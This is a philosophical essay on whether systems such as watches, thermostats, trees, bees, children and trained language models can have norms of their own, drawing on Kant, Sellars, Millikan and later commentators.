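# Whether a system can have norms of its own: Kant, Sellars and Millikan

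## Norms, instrumental functions and four senses of "its own"

A norm is a standard that a thing or an act can meet or fail to meet. Sentences can be ungrammatical, bodies can be unhealthy, and knives can be blunt. Philosophers have long disagreed about where such standards come from. The standard for a knife seems to come from people, who make knives to cut with. The heart is a harder case because nobody designed it, yet a doctor who says that a stopped heart has failed does not mean only that it no longer does what somebody wanted. The question is whether a system can ever have a standard of its own, or whether the standard always comes from someone who judges, designs or uses the system.

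Three philosophers' answers still shape the debate. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that only a being able to act on its own idea of a law is subject to norms in the full sense, though he gave plants and animals a special status as "natural purposes". Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), an American who built on Kant, held that clocks and animals can fall short of how they ought to be, but that such standards rest on what people with the right concepts ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit functionalist treatment of thought. Ruth Millikan (born 1933), Sellars's student, holds that natural selection gives organs and behaviours "proper functions", and that these are norms even though nobody endorses them.

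### Norms and regularities

A regularity is a pattern in what happens. It can have exceptions, but an exception is not a failure. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury was drifting from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The prediction was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity corrected it in 1915. By contrast, when a heart stops, it is still true that hearts are for pumping blood, and something is wrong with that heart. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) draw the same distinction in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*. They write that a bacterium can fail to move up a sugar gradient, but that it makes little if any sense to say that a planet has failed to follow an orbit.

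English uses "ought" both for what we predict a thing will do and for what it is supposed to do. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, distinguishes the two uses with the example of a pen. A dropped pen ought to fall, and a pen pressed to paper ought to release ink. If the dropped pen hung in the air, we would be astonished, but we wouldn't call it a bad pen or complain to the manufacturer. In a second example, the two uses conflict. A driver who returns to a car whose headlights have been on for hours and now barely glow reasonably expects it not to start, even though it is still supposed to.

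Counting cases does not identify the norm either. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru repeats Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though most never do. The standard for sperm therefore can't be what they usually do.

Philosophers disagree about how broadly to use the word "norm." Thompson, in *Norms of Life*, defines a norm as a principle that sorts things into those in accord with it and those not. Millikan's usage, which Capraru adopts, is looser and covers any measure from which departures are possible, even a numerical average. That seems too loose to distinguish failure from mere departure, since a woman two inches taller than the average has departed from it without failing at anything. Capraru accepts the looseness and its consequence that some norms are not "oughts." On this view, the heart is under a norm to pump blood, but the norm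 prescribes nothing to anyone. Much of the disagreement between Millikan and her critics is about whether a standard that prescribes nothing is still a norm in the full sense.

### Three relations to a norm

We can know that a norm applies to something without knowing how the thing relates to that norm. At least, we can assess the thing by it. For example, we can assess a stopped watch at any time by whether it shows the right time. Twice a day it does, but never because it grasps that watches should.

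Behaving as a norm requires is different from acting because one grasps the norm, and the difference is easiest to see in speech. Thompson uses the example of the rule that an English verb agrees in number with its subject, so that "dogs run" is correct and "dogs runs" is not. A two-year-old who says "dogs run" has met the rule without knowing that it exists. A foreign student who starts to say "runs", remembers the lesson and drops the "s" has acted on the rule. Someone who grasps a norm may still violate it. A liar, for example, grasps the norm of truthfulness and could hardly lie without grasping it.

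Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, illustrates the contrast with a recording and a courtroom witness. Both may produce the words "The defendant was at the scene", and both may be accurate. We can evaluate the recording, but only the witness has obligations to uphold or violate. Sarma holds that a system either has the capacity to be governed by norms or is merely open to evaluation by them, with nothing in between, though agents may use the capacity more or less well. Child development makes this hard to believe. A child repeats what she hears at two and corrects her little brother's verbs at six, but the capacity did not arrive on any particular day in between. Sarma could reply that the child had the underlying architecture from birth. That reply depends on what the architecture is, which the child's behaviour at two will not settle.

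Much of the argument about whether machines can be moral agents depends on this same distinction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports a sceptical view that current AI systems cannot act for reasons, only in accordance with them.

### Instrumental functions

An instrumental function is what a thing is for, relative to the purposes of someone who made it or uses it. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) opens with the example of a loaded stapler that will not staple, which counts as faulty because a human being designed it to staple.

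A household thermostat is a more instructive case, because it seems to have an aim. Its owner turns the dial to a set point of 20 degrees. When a sensor measures a temperature below the set point, a switch fires the boiler until the room is warm enough. Suppose the switch jams and the room falls to 14. The thermostat has failed, but 20 degrees doesn't matter to the thermostat. The set point is 20 because the owner likes a warm room. If the owner goes on holiday and turns the dial down to 14, the same jammed switch leaves the room at the right temperature.

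On an older view, the thermostat would have its goal without any owner. Capraru describes this view using a homing missile, which tends to meet its target from many starting points and after many deflections because it is disposed to correct for them. Many writers in cybernetics, the mid-century study of self-correcting systems, used "goal" literally for the state toward which a system keeps correcting. A badly calibrated thermostat is a problem for this view. Its dial is set to 20, but it keeps the room at 23, correcting for every draught. Judged by its corrections alone, it has a goal of 23 and reaches it. We can say it is three degrees out only by appealing to the dial, and therefore to the owner. Capraru also declines to treat such end states as goals in their own right and calls them "homestates" instead.

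If someone takes the thermostat off the wall and uses it to wedge a door open, a dead sensor no longer matters, but a slippery casing does. Barandiaran and Egbert observe that the same object can be broken for one purpose and fine in another setting. In *The normativity of artefacts*, Franssen gives the example of a burnt-out iron that makes an excellent paperweight, better than a working iron because nobody will need it back to press a shirt.

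Franssen also limits this freedom. A screwdriver that cannot lift the lid of a paint tin is unsuitable as a tin-opener rather than a malfunctioning one. Without that limit, a sugar cube would be a malfunctioning aeroplane because it cannot fly anyone anywhere. By this reasoning, a thermostat that slides across the floor is only a poor choice of doorstop, and it is still a thermostat, possibly a broken one. The present user's purpose determines which failure matters now, but whether the object is malfunctioning depends on what its designer made it to do.

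Theories of artefact function differ over how much a function depends on intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* places Karen Neander near one end. On her view, a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. Beth Preston, at the other end, looks to the history of reproduction, meaning the effect for which people kept copying things of that kind. An account based only on intentions has trouble explaining why hammering is just an improvised use of a shoe. If only history counts, a new invention that does not work has no function that it fails to perform, since it has no ancestors. Millikan combines intentions and history, and on her account a failed prototype gets its function from its inventor's intention.

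On every theory in this range, examining an object alone is not enough to find its function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, gives the example of the Newcomen steam engine, an early engine that drove pumps by rocking a great beam. A complete account of its boiler, valve, cylinder and piston shows that the engine can drive a pump, but not that driving pumps is what it is for, any more than the solidity of an electric guitar shows that guitars are for smashing loudspeakers. De Ridder then makes the same point about the heart. Studying hearts and their behaviour, however closely, does not establish that pumping blood is their function rather than one of the things they do. One also has to consider the rest of the organism, or its ancestors. This rules out the simplest reading of "a norm of its own", on which the heart's norm would be in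 the heart in the way that its muscle fibres are.

### What the corkscrew's "ought" is about

Some philosophers deny that "This corkscrew ought to open bottles" is a normative statement about a corkscrew. Vaesen takes Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy as the leading examples. Both explain all normativity by reasons, which only agents have. By Raz's definition, a norm must have subjects, who are the people required to behave in a certain way. For Dancy, saying that a knife ought to be sharp is normative only if it favours some action, such as an engineer's making sharp knives. On this approach, the corkscrew sentence either reports an expectation or is an indirect remark about what the manufacturer should have done.

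Vaesen argues that neither paraphrase works. The first fails for the car with the flat battery, because the driver's expectation differs from the "ought". The second fails for an old car that has worn out. The car is malfunctioning and is a poor means of transport, but its designer did nothing wrong, because nobody can build a car that lasts for ever. Vaesen instead proposes that the "ought" is conditional on a role. A machine ought to produce eleven when given seven and four if it is to count as an adder, and the thing in the drawer ought to draw corks if it is to count as a corkscrew.

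The example of the worn-out car does count against blaming the maker, but not against Franssen's account, which mainly concerns the user. On Franssen's analysis, to call something a malfunctioning corkscrew is to say that it has features which give a person reason not to use it for opening bottles. A worn-out car likewise gives anyone with an appointment a reason to take the bus, whether or not anyone is to blame for its condition. Franssen derives this result from Dancy's own account of reasons, without assuming any norm addressed to the artifact itself. In one example, somebody presents a strange contraption as a new kind of corkscrew, but nobody, including its designer, can open a bottle with it. We would be inclined to say that it isn't a corkscrew. If the designer then finds that a component is missing, we would instead say that it is a corkscrew, but a malfunctioning one.

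Vaesen seems right that the sentence is about the corkscrew, but Franssen better explains why anyone should care whether the sentence is true. Vaesen concedes that the arguments may not be decisive, and falls back on the usefulness of artefact norms for making sense of engineering. For the question of ownership, it matters more that both accounts make the norm depend on people. Franssen's account requires a possible user, and Vaesen's requires somebody for whom the object counts as a corkscrew. On either account, the corkscrew would have nothing to fail at in a world where nobody ever wanted to open a bottle.

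The same issue arises for meaning. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The "20" on the thermostat's dial is about a temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A woman's thought that the room is cold seems to be about the room whether or not anyone interprets her. Philosophers call this kind of intentionality original, and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which applies the distinction to language models, calls it intrinsic. Intentionality is connected with norms because a state that is about something can usually be wrong about it. If the dial's meaning comes from its interpreters, so does the standard by which it can be wrong.

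The line between the two kinds may not be clean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Grindrod's attempt to apply Millikan's theory of language to language models. Grindrod holds that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and outside affairs. The survey objects that, even if this is right, it doesn't tell us whether the model performs the mapping intentionally, and so gives no reason to credit the model with a mind. The objection is fair, but it allows that words could get their meaning from something other than an interpreter and still not be words that the system means. The simple contrast leaves out this possibility.

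### Four things "its own" can mean

The phrase "a norm of its own" combines at least four ideas, which are named separately here only to make the accounts easier to compare. Kant, Sellars and Millikan do not divide it this way, and each would think some of the four ideas more important than others.

In one sense, a norm is a system's own if it does not come from another's purposes. Corkscrews and thermostats fail this test. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) applies it to AI using Aristotle's contrast between an oak, whose growth belongs to its nature, and a bed, whose function a carpenter imposes on the wood. On that account, an AI system's objectives are like the bed's function, because training and deployment impose them from outside. Barandiaran and Egbert reach a similar verdict on robots and coffee machines, but qualify it with "thus far". Natural selection has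 no purposes, so a norm that it fixes passes the test. Barandiaran and Egbert are still dissatisfied with such norms, because they depend on what happened to an animal's ancestors and not on how the animal is organised now.

A norm can also be a system's own in that the system has a *stake* in it, gaining or losing depending on whether it meets the norm. An antelope loses if it cannot find water, whereas a thermostat loses nothing when the room goes cold. Source and stake can be separate in nature, as in Capraru's example of the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*. The parasite changes the behaviour of the mice it infects, and does so because the change helps it spread. The mouse's altered behaviour has a function that nobody intended, but it does not help the mouse stay alive.

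*Detection* is a system's ability to register its own failure. The thermostat comes close, but the gap it registers between the room's temperature and the dial setting is an error in the room, not in the thermostat. If its sensor sticks at 20, the pipes can freeze without any correction from the device. A better model might run a self-test and light a warning lamp. It would then detect some of its own failures, but the standard would still come from the owner, and the device would still have no stake in it.

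The most demanding sense is *endorsement*, in which the system can accept the norm as a good one, or reject or revise it. A programmable thermostat that lowers its set point at midnight does not revise a norm, because it only follows a schedule that someone entered. A shop assistant's sales quota comes from the firm, so by the test of source it is not her own. But she loses by missing it, knows when she has missed it, and can decide that it is unfair and say so. People live under many norms that they did not originate but can make their own.

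All four ideas assume that the answer is to be found in the system. *Asymmetric Communication* rejects this assumption. On its view, a place in a normative practice is a standing that people confer through "scorekeeping", or keeping track of what one another are committed to, rather than a capacity that a system has or lacks. Like being licensed to drive, this standing cannot be discovered by examining whoever has it. If this is right, source, stake, detection and endorsement are at most considerations that people weigh before conferring the standing. But the view must also explain whose norms the scorekeepers themselves answer to. Thompson reports Robert Brandom's argument that punishing people for crying "wolf" teaches them what the word means only if the community punishes correctly, when there is no wolf. By the same reasoning, people must already be answerable to norms before they can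 confer the standing on anything else.

### Six cases

A watch is the simplest test case for the rival accounts. Its wheels turn one another, but it corrects nothing, and its only function is instrumental. A thermostat adds correction. A heart adds a norm that apparently nobody gave it, but it also raises a new puzzle because it is part of an animal. Thompson imagines an object with the shape of a heart and the ability to pump that comes into existence in outer space. Thompson argues that it would not be a heart, since it would have no blood to pump and no body to serve. Perhaps, then, the norm belongs to the animal and only by extension to the organ.

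A *dancing honeybee* is a whole animal, and its behaviour can be mistaken. A forager that has found food returns to the hive and waggles along a short line on the comb. The angle of the line to the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the length of the run gives the distance. If the dance is wrong, the other bees fly to a place with no food, but no bee can state the rule that was broken. A *child learning to speak* begins in a similar position, producing patterns that adults encourage or correct, but eventually can state the rules, teach them and object to them. An account of norms has to explain this change.

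The last case is a *trained language model*, the kind of system behind current chatbots. Sarma describes how these models are usually made. Engineers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. People then rank samples of its output, a second model learns to score text as those people would, and further training pushes the first model toward high scores. This looks like setting a thermostat's dial on a very large scale, since the developers' purposes determine every setting. But the trained model is less like a thermostat, because the most advanced models can, according to *Artificial Persons* (2026), govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents that go far beyond lists of what is permitted and forbidden.

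Sarma draws the opposite conclusion from the training itself. Sarma argues that giving every text a single score makes all values tradeable against one another, whereas a norm marks some things as simply impermissible. The argument is weakest where it moves from the training to the finished system. The scoring model no longer runs in ordinary use, and the shape of the training signal cannot alone show what training has left behind in the network, which has to be investigated. The evidence in *Artificial Persons* is also limited, because it is about behaviour, and Sarma grants that these systems can mimic norm-governed behaviour with high fidelity but denies that they ever produce it because they grasp the norm.

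## Kant on machines and organisms: why survival is not a norm for a mechanism

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant compared a watch with a tree to explain why we think of living things in terms of purposes even though nobody built them. A purpose sets a norm, a standard by which a thing can succeed or fail. A watch that runs down and a tree that dies both seem to have failed at something, and Kant's account helps us decide whether either has failed by a standard of its own.

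### The tree and the watch

For Kant, being useful to something does not make a thing a purpose of nature. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe, it left stretches of sand, and pine forests later spread there because pines grow well in sand. The sea's retreat fully explains the sand, so we have no reason to think that the sand is there for the pines. Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* (*Naturzweck* means "natural purpose"), takes the principle behind this example to be that saying one thing is for another offers an explanation, in which the benefit is part of the reason why the thing is there.

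Looking designed is not enough to make something a natural purpose either. A traveller who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of an apparently empty country will conclude that a person drew it, since wind and waves would almost never produce one. The hexagon has a purpose behind it, but it is a product of art. A natural purpose must also be a product of nature, and Kant provisionally describes it as both cause and effect of itself.

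A tree fits this description in three ways. It produces other trees of its species, so the species keeps producing itself. It produces itself as an individual, because it grows by turning what it absorbs into wood of its own kind, not just by piling up material. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree grows its leaves, the leaves support the trunk, and stripping them repeatedly kills the tree. Kant adds that a bud grafted onto a different tree still grows into its own kind, so we could regard every twig as a separate plant living off the rest.

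Kant then sets two conditions on a natural purpose. Its parts must exist and have their form only through their relation to the whole. They must also produce one another's form, so that no outside maker has to supply it. Huneman (2017) calls these the design criterion and the epigenesis criterion. Epigenesis is the theory that an embryo forms anew instead of growing from a ready-made miniature. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains that current theories of self-maintenance revise Kant by putting self-organisation ahead of design.

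A watch meets only the design criterion. Each wheel is there for the sake of the other parts, but it moves them without making them. A watchmaker who had an idea of the whole watch shaped the wheels. A watch does not produce other watches, replace a lost wheel, correct a fault in its manufacture or repair itself. Kant concludes that a machine has only moving force, while an organism also has formative force, by which it organises the material it takes in. Keeping itself running would not give a watch formative force. An automatic wristwatch winds its own spring from the movements of the wearer's arm, but it only passes motion along, and none of its parts grew from the others.

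### Why stopping is not a failure for a watch

Kant does not state that survival is not a norm for a mechanism. The claim is a reconstruction from what he wrote about mechanisms and purposes, and the argument goes like this:

1. Every state of a mechanism follows from the forces of its parts, together with whatever acts on them from outside.
2. When the mechanism runs down, its stopping follows from those forces as lawfully as its running did.
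3. So nothing in the mechanism makes running a success and stopping a failure.
4. A standard that could do this enters only with a purpose.
5. The purpose of a watch lies in its maker.

A stopped watch has therefore failed by the standards of its maker or wearer, but not by any standard of its own.

Kant's text supports some of these steps better than others. In §§75–77 of the *Critique of Judgment*, he describes mechanical production as a whole resulting from its parts, their forces and their capacity to combine by themselves. This explains how a whole comes to exist, but the argument depends on a claim about how it keeps working. Kreines's discussion of a watch spring makes it reasonable to extend Kant's account to that claim. Given its shape and material, the spring behaves in the watch just as the same piece of metal would anywhere. As it uncoils, it pushes more weakly, until it can no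 longer overcome the friction in the gears. A manufacturer could also have made a spring that broke when wound or that squeaked, and it would have followed the laws of nature just as fully.

The best evidence for the step from lawfulness to the absence of failure is Kant's remark in §77 that when we think of a whole as the product of its parts and their forces, we get no concept of it as a purpose. The remark is about purposes, so the argument still needs a link between purposes and norms. Kant provides one in an earlier version of the book's introduction, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normativity of Nature*. He judges that an eye ought to have been suitable for seeing, and he bases this "ought" on our thinking of the eye as formed according to a prior concept.

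The passage about the eye shows that a purpose can bring an "ought" with it, but not that only a purpose can. This is the weakest point in the reconstruction, and Millikan uses natural selection to try to find another source for the "ought". Kant did have a reason to reject one alternative, on which matter sets a standard for itself. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later part of the same book, he sides with the naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who thought it contrary to reason that raw matter had given itself a purposive, self-preserving form. That reason depends on the biology of the time. The final step, about the maker, does not, because Kant writes in §65 that the cause of a watch lies outside it, in a being that acts on ideas.

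The argument allows that a thing can fail while obeying the laws of nature, so a bridge that collapses is not a counterexample. Suppose a natural rock arch falls in the same storm as the bridge, under the same stresses. An engineer's calculation of the forces could be the same for both, but only the bridge has failed to do what it was for, because people built it to get across the river.

The word "mechanical" can describe how a thing runs or how it came to exist. A watch is mechanical only in the first sense, because its parts would never assemble themselves. Hannah Ginsborg, a leading interpreter of Kant's views on purposes, argues on these grounds that machines resist mechanical explanation just as organisms do. McLaughlin, in *Mechanical Explanation in the “Critique of the Teleological Power of Judgment”*, accepts the point about machines but thinks that organisms resist it for a different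 reason. A watch needs an idea in somebody's mind to bring its parts together, whereas an organism seems to need a whole that causes its own parts.

McLaughlin considers several things Kant could have meant by "mechanical". The word could cover everything that happens by natural causes as opposed to freedom, or everything that falls under the empirical laws of physics. It could also refer to the transfer of motion between bodies, as opposed to the forces that matter has in itself. McLaughlin prefers a fourth meaning, in which the parts of a thing determine the whole. This fits how eighteenth-century readers thought about machines, which a person can take apart and put back together.

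The argument about the watch depends on this fourth meaning. If "mechanical" meant only "having natural causes", the watchmaker's work would be mechanical too, since Kant thinks that human actions fit into the causal order of nature, and the argument could not contrast the watch's forces with its purpose. On McLaughlin's preferred meaning it can, because the parts explain why the watch runs or stops, and the watchmaker's idea explains why those parts are together.

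### Purposes as a rule for judging

Unlike a watch, an organism has parts that produce one another, so a standard for it need not come from a maker. But a dying tree follows the laws of physics and chemistry just as a stopping watch does, so if the tree is only a very complicated mechanism, the same argument applies to it. Kant cannot reply that the tree is more than a mechanism, because he denies that we can know this.

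Kant's reason depends on a distinction between two uses of judgement. In determining judgement we apply a concept we already have, as when we classify a tree as an elm. In reflecting judgement we start with a particular thing and look for a concept that would make sense of it. The concept of a natural purpose belongs to reflecting judgement. Kant calls it "regulative" because it guides our thinking about organisms without telling us what they are, as a "constitutive" concept would.

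Kant argues that human beings can make sense of certain things in nature only by thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He does not defend the further claim that only such a cause could have produced them. We add purposes to nature in thought, as a guide, he writes, rather than observing them there. Saying that a tree's leaves are there to feed it therefore goes beyond what observation alone could show.

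The same distinction resolves what Kant calls an antinomy, an apparent conflict between two principles that both seem unavoidable. One is that we must judge everything in nature by mechanical laws, and the other is that we cannot judge some products of nature by mechanical laws alone. These would contradict each other as claims about the world, since either all production is possible by mechanical laws alone or some is not, but they can coexist as rules for research. A botanist can look for the pressures that lift sap up a trunk and also ask what the sap is for.

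Kant traces the need for both rules to the human mind. We understand a whole by starting from its parts, so we can make sense of a whole that shapes its own parts only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first. Kant's example is a house built to rent out. The house produces the rent, but the idea of the rent led somebody to build the house. A mind that could take in a whole directly and see its parts as following from it would not need the idea of a purpose. Kant needs such a mind only to be possible, not to exist, to show that the need for purposes may come from us rather than from the tree.

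This is why Kant can say in the same paragraph that it is absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention has ordered, and that it is presumptuous to claim that nature contains no hidden mechanical basis for the grass.

Kant still writes that a regulative principle holds for human judgement just as necessarily as an objective one would. Anatomists can no more give up the maxim that nothing in an organism is in vain than physicists can give up the principle that nothing happens by chance. In §76 Kant even gives moral obligation a partly similar status. A purely rational being, with no sensuous side, would find no difference between what it ought to do and what it does, so the word "ought" reflects the kind of beings we are. A standard can therefore depend on our constitution and still bind us. But moral obligation binds the being that thinks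 of the law and can act on that idea, whereas the maxim about organisms binds the anatomists who study them, not the organisms themselves.

### Whose norm does a sick tree violate?

Dutch elm disease is a good test. Bark beetles carry a fungus into an elm, where it spreads through the vessels that bring water up from the roots. The tree reacts by plugging the infected vessels with gum and with growths from neighbouring cells. The plugs can slow the fungus, but they also cut off water to the leaves, and the tree often dies. Every stage has a physical and chemical explanation, and the disease is also a clear case of a tree's parts ceasing to maintain one another.

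Kant comes close to such a case in §64. He notes that when a plant is injured, the remaining parts can make up for what is missing, and that a part which meets an obstacle may grow abnormally but still keep the plant alive. In the *Methodology* he adds that nobody can regard miscarriages as ends of nature. So Kant distinguishes what an organism's growth is for from what sometimes happens. His interpreters disagree about how to understand this distinction.

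Ginsborg's reading is the most favourable to the claim that the elm has norms of its own. It starts from a puzzle about the phrase "natural purpose", since a purpose seems to require design, which a natural thing seems to exclude. Ginsborg's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* reports, is that we can hold organisms to normative standards without supposing that anyone designed them to meet those standards. On this reading, we can say that the elm's vessels ought to be open without having a creator or a forester in mind.

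The difficulty is where the standard comes from. In Ginsborg's example of the horseshoe crab, we take the first specimens to be as they ought to be, and only then can we form the rule that these crabs ought to have eight legs. By the same procedure, a botanist who had seen only diseased elms would take plugged vessels to be as they ought to be. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers a similar worry about Ginsborg's theory of concepts, that feeling a response to be appropriate does not make it so, and answers that Ginsborg is explaining how we can have concepts with standards at all, not guaranteeing that each judgement is correct. That answer allows the botanist to be mistaken, but it does not identify what in the elm the botanist has got wrong.

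The same reviewer doubts that Ginsborg's defence of norms extends to organisms. Kant thought that we could understand the structure of an eye only through the idea of a purpose. Darwin explained it by a long series of accidents, so we no longer need that idea. Biologists still talk about functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but this shows only that the talk needs some basis, which might not be Kant's. The encyclopedia also reports a more basic disagreement from Claus Beisbart, who argues that we can understand a natural purpose simply by thinking of its parts as producing one another, without appealing to norms. If Beisbart is right, the elm could be a natural purpose even if its illness violated no norm.

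Kreines accepts that purposes involve norms but denies that we can know the elm to have a purpose. To say that the vessels are for carrying water to the leaves is to say that they are there because they carry it. But the vessels had to exist before they could carry anything, and an effect cannot produce its own cause. Kant's only solution is that an idea of the whole tree came first, as the thought of the rent came before the house. We do not know that any mind had such an idea. On Kreines's reading, then, the elm appears to us to have a purpose, but we can neither confirm this nor use it to explain anything.

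The idea of purpose is still useful in research. Someone who mistakes an unfamiliar device for a natural object might record its odd behaviour as a law of nature and stop there, while someone who takes it for an artefact would ask what its parts were for and open it up. Similarly, a botanist who asks what an elm's vessels are for is more likely to cut into a wilting branch and find the gum. The question leads to a mechanical explanation that makes no use of purposes. When the botanist calls the tree sick, he is marking where to look, not reporting a standard that anyone knows the tree to have.

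On Kreines's reading, if the elm had a purpose in Kant's demanding sense, the elm's origin would lie in the idea of some intelligence. By the test of source, its norm would then be no more its own than the watch's is. Yet Kant meant his second condition to exclude a form imposed from outside, and Kreines acknowledges that the two conditions seem to conflict. This helps explain why Kant calls a natural purpose inexplicable.

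Breitenbach, in *Biological Purposiveness and Analogical Reflection*, thinks the comparison with artefacts has misled interpreters. Comparing a tree to a watch helps us understand how the tree's parts fit together, but not how it seems to work for its own survival. Breitenbach argues that the better comparison is with our own reason, which sets itself ends and organises its activities to keep itself going. The comparison does not require trees to resemble minds. Kant's model for this kind of thinking is a handmill used as a symbol of a state under an absolute ruler. The two look nothing alike, but we can think in the same way about how they work.

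This explains why it is natural to say that the elm is fighting the fungus. We think of the elm plugging its vessels as we would think of a person who shuts a door against smoke and then runs out of air. The analogy also lets us call the plugging a defence that went wrong, because people's plans go wrong too. Breitenbach adds that we need the analogy to see something as alive at all, and that it picks out real structures for biologists to study. But we cannot check, independently of the analogy, whether the tree is really striving for anything. On this reading, the illness violates a norm that we know from our own case and extend to the tree. The vessels are blocked whether or not we extend it, but the blockage counts as a setback only under the analogy.

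McLaughlin's account of mechanism leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. A biologist has to describe the elm as a whole, in which the crown and the roots depend on each other, but has to explain it by its parts, such as the fungus, the gum and the falling water pressure. The idea of the whole was a cause of the watch, because it guided the watchmaker, but for the elm it is only a means of recognising what kind of thing we are studying. The illness is then a departure from the description we need in order to study the tree.

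This matches how people study plant diseases, but McLaughlin admits it leaves a gap in Kant's theory. Kant needs explanation by parts to be unavoidable for us without being a fact about things. If it is merely the method scientists have used since the seventeenth century, it is avoidable. If every concept of a physical object already involves composition from parts, as some of Kant's later notes suggest, then the elm is a mechanism. McLaughlin remarks that a Newton of the blade of grass would then be almost inevitable. The argument about the watch would apply fully to the elm, and the elm's death would be no more a failure in itself than a spring stopping.

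A standard can be "one of ours" because it depends on our purposes or because we are the ones who judge by it. The watch's standard is ours in both senses, but the elm's is ours only in the second. A timber merchant may be glad that the elm is dying, but that does not make it healthy. Whether it is sick depends on whether its parts are maintaining one another, not on anyone's plans for the wood, so in this sense the standard concerns the elm alone. A watch has no comparable standard, since its function is only instrumental. But Kant gives us no grounds for saying that the elm's standard would hold if nobody were there to judge. Without judges, the vessels would still clog and the leaves would still wilt, but we could not claim to know that anything had gone wrong.

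## Kant on acting from the idea of a law

Kant thought that the ability to judge what one ought to do, and to act on that judgement, separates beings that are subject to norms in the full sense from everything else in nature. A person who breaks a promise can judge that she ought to have kept it, and she could have made that judgement beforehand and acted on it, whereas an elm cannot judge whether its vessels ought to be open.

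### Working by laws and acting on them

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to the representation of laws, that is, according to its idea of them. He calls this ability a will. Because deriving actions from laws requires reasoning, he identifies the will with practical reason.

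Suppose a woman slips on an icy kerb. She falls according to the law of gravity, whether or not she has heard of it. At the next crossing she waits at a red light because she thinks pedestrians should. This time her idea of the rule is part of the reason she stands still.

Kant applies this distinction to morality. He holds that a morally good action must be done for the sake of the moral law, because an action done for any other reason conforms to the law only by luck. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only to keep his customers will cheat the ones he never expects to see again.

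Kant also denies that the purpose of reason is to keep us alive and happy. If that were nature's aim, he argues, instinct would have achieved it more reliably. He assumes that every organ or capacity of a living thing is the one best suited to its purpose. Since reason is poorly suited to keeping us alive and happy, he concludes that it has another purpose, which is to produce a good will.

The assumption is weak. It is a version of the maxim about organisms that Kant later treated as a guide for our judgement, not as something we know. Natural selection need not produce the best possible instrument, and reasoning may well have helped our ancestors survive. But one part of the argument does not depend on the assumption. A newborn baby sucks without any idea that it needs milk. If a creature only had to stay alive, it could do so without representing any law, so keeping itself alive does not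 show that it has a will.

### The freedom of a turnspit

Kant also argues that a will needs more than being moved from within. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he rejects some philosophers' view that an action is free whenever its immediate cause lies inside the agent. In this sense a projectile moves freely once it is in flight, and so do the hands of a clock, because the clock moves them itself. People would be free in the same sense, because their own ideas and desires produce their actions. Kant calls this a "wretched subterfuge" that gives people only the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up.

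His reason is that what I want now results from how I was a moment ago, that state results from an earlier one, and I have no power over the past. This is still true if the causes are thoughts rather than physical movements. Kant takes from Leibniz the contrast between a material automaton, driven by matter, and a spiritual automaton, driven by ideas, and he counts both as parts of the mechanism of nature. If we added self-consciousness to one of the mechanical figures that Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century, we would have a "thinking automaton", and it would be wrong to take its own spontaneity for freedom.

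This complicates the distinction in the *Groundwork*. An idea of a law could presumably cause a spiritual automaton to act. Kant says it makes no difference whether the inner causes are instincts or conceptions of reason, so long as earlier events determined them. Acting on the representation of a law must therefore involve more than being caused to act by an idea of that law.

For Kant, the missing element is independence from natural causes. He reconciles this independence with science by confining natural causation to things as they appear to us in time. He holds that if we knew a man thoroughly enough, we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still call him free, because he also exists as a thing in himself, outside time. Kant admits that this solution is hard to explain clearly, but asks whether anyone has a better one.

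Interpreters disagree about how to understand the solution. Hanna (2009), in *Freedom, Teleology, and Rational Causation*, describes two standard readings. One holds that a timeless self causes events in the physical world, and the other that freedom is an idea under which we must regard ourselves. Hanna proposes a third, which grounds freedom in the goal-directedness of living organisms. If Hanna is right, a rational agent is more like the elm than like any clockwork, but differs from the elm in having an idea of a law.

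We can accept part of Kant's complaint without any of these theories. A turnspit and a smoker who craves a cigarette are both moved from within, but only the smoker can ask whether the craving is a good reason to light one. Asking this may not require freedom from natural causes. Kant would insist that moral responsibility does require such freedom, but the smoker differs from the turnspit whether or not the smoker has it.

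### Why a missed target breaks no imperative

Kant reserves the word "ought" for beings that can grasp a law but can also fail to act on it. This excludes a turnspit, which cannot grasp a law, and a perfectly good will, such as God's, which is purely rational and so cannot fail to act on one.

The same is true of advice that has nothing to do with morality. A hypothetical imperative prescribes an action as a means to an end that someone wills or might will. For example, anyone who wants to divide a line exactly in half should draw two arcs from its endpoints. The end does not have to be good. Kant puts a doctor's instructions for curing a patient on the same level as a poisoner's instructions for killing one, since each set serves its purpose perfectly. We can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end, so Kant does not count such imperatives as laws.

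A hypothetical imperative binds us, for as long as we keep the end, because of what willing is. Kant writes that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means that are in his control, insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Willing something, unlike wishing for it, involves thinking of oneself as bringing it about. Without the qualification about reason, anyone who neglected the means would never have willed the end, and so nobody could break a hypothetical imperative.

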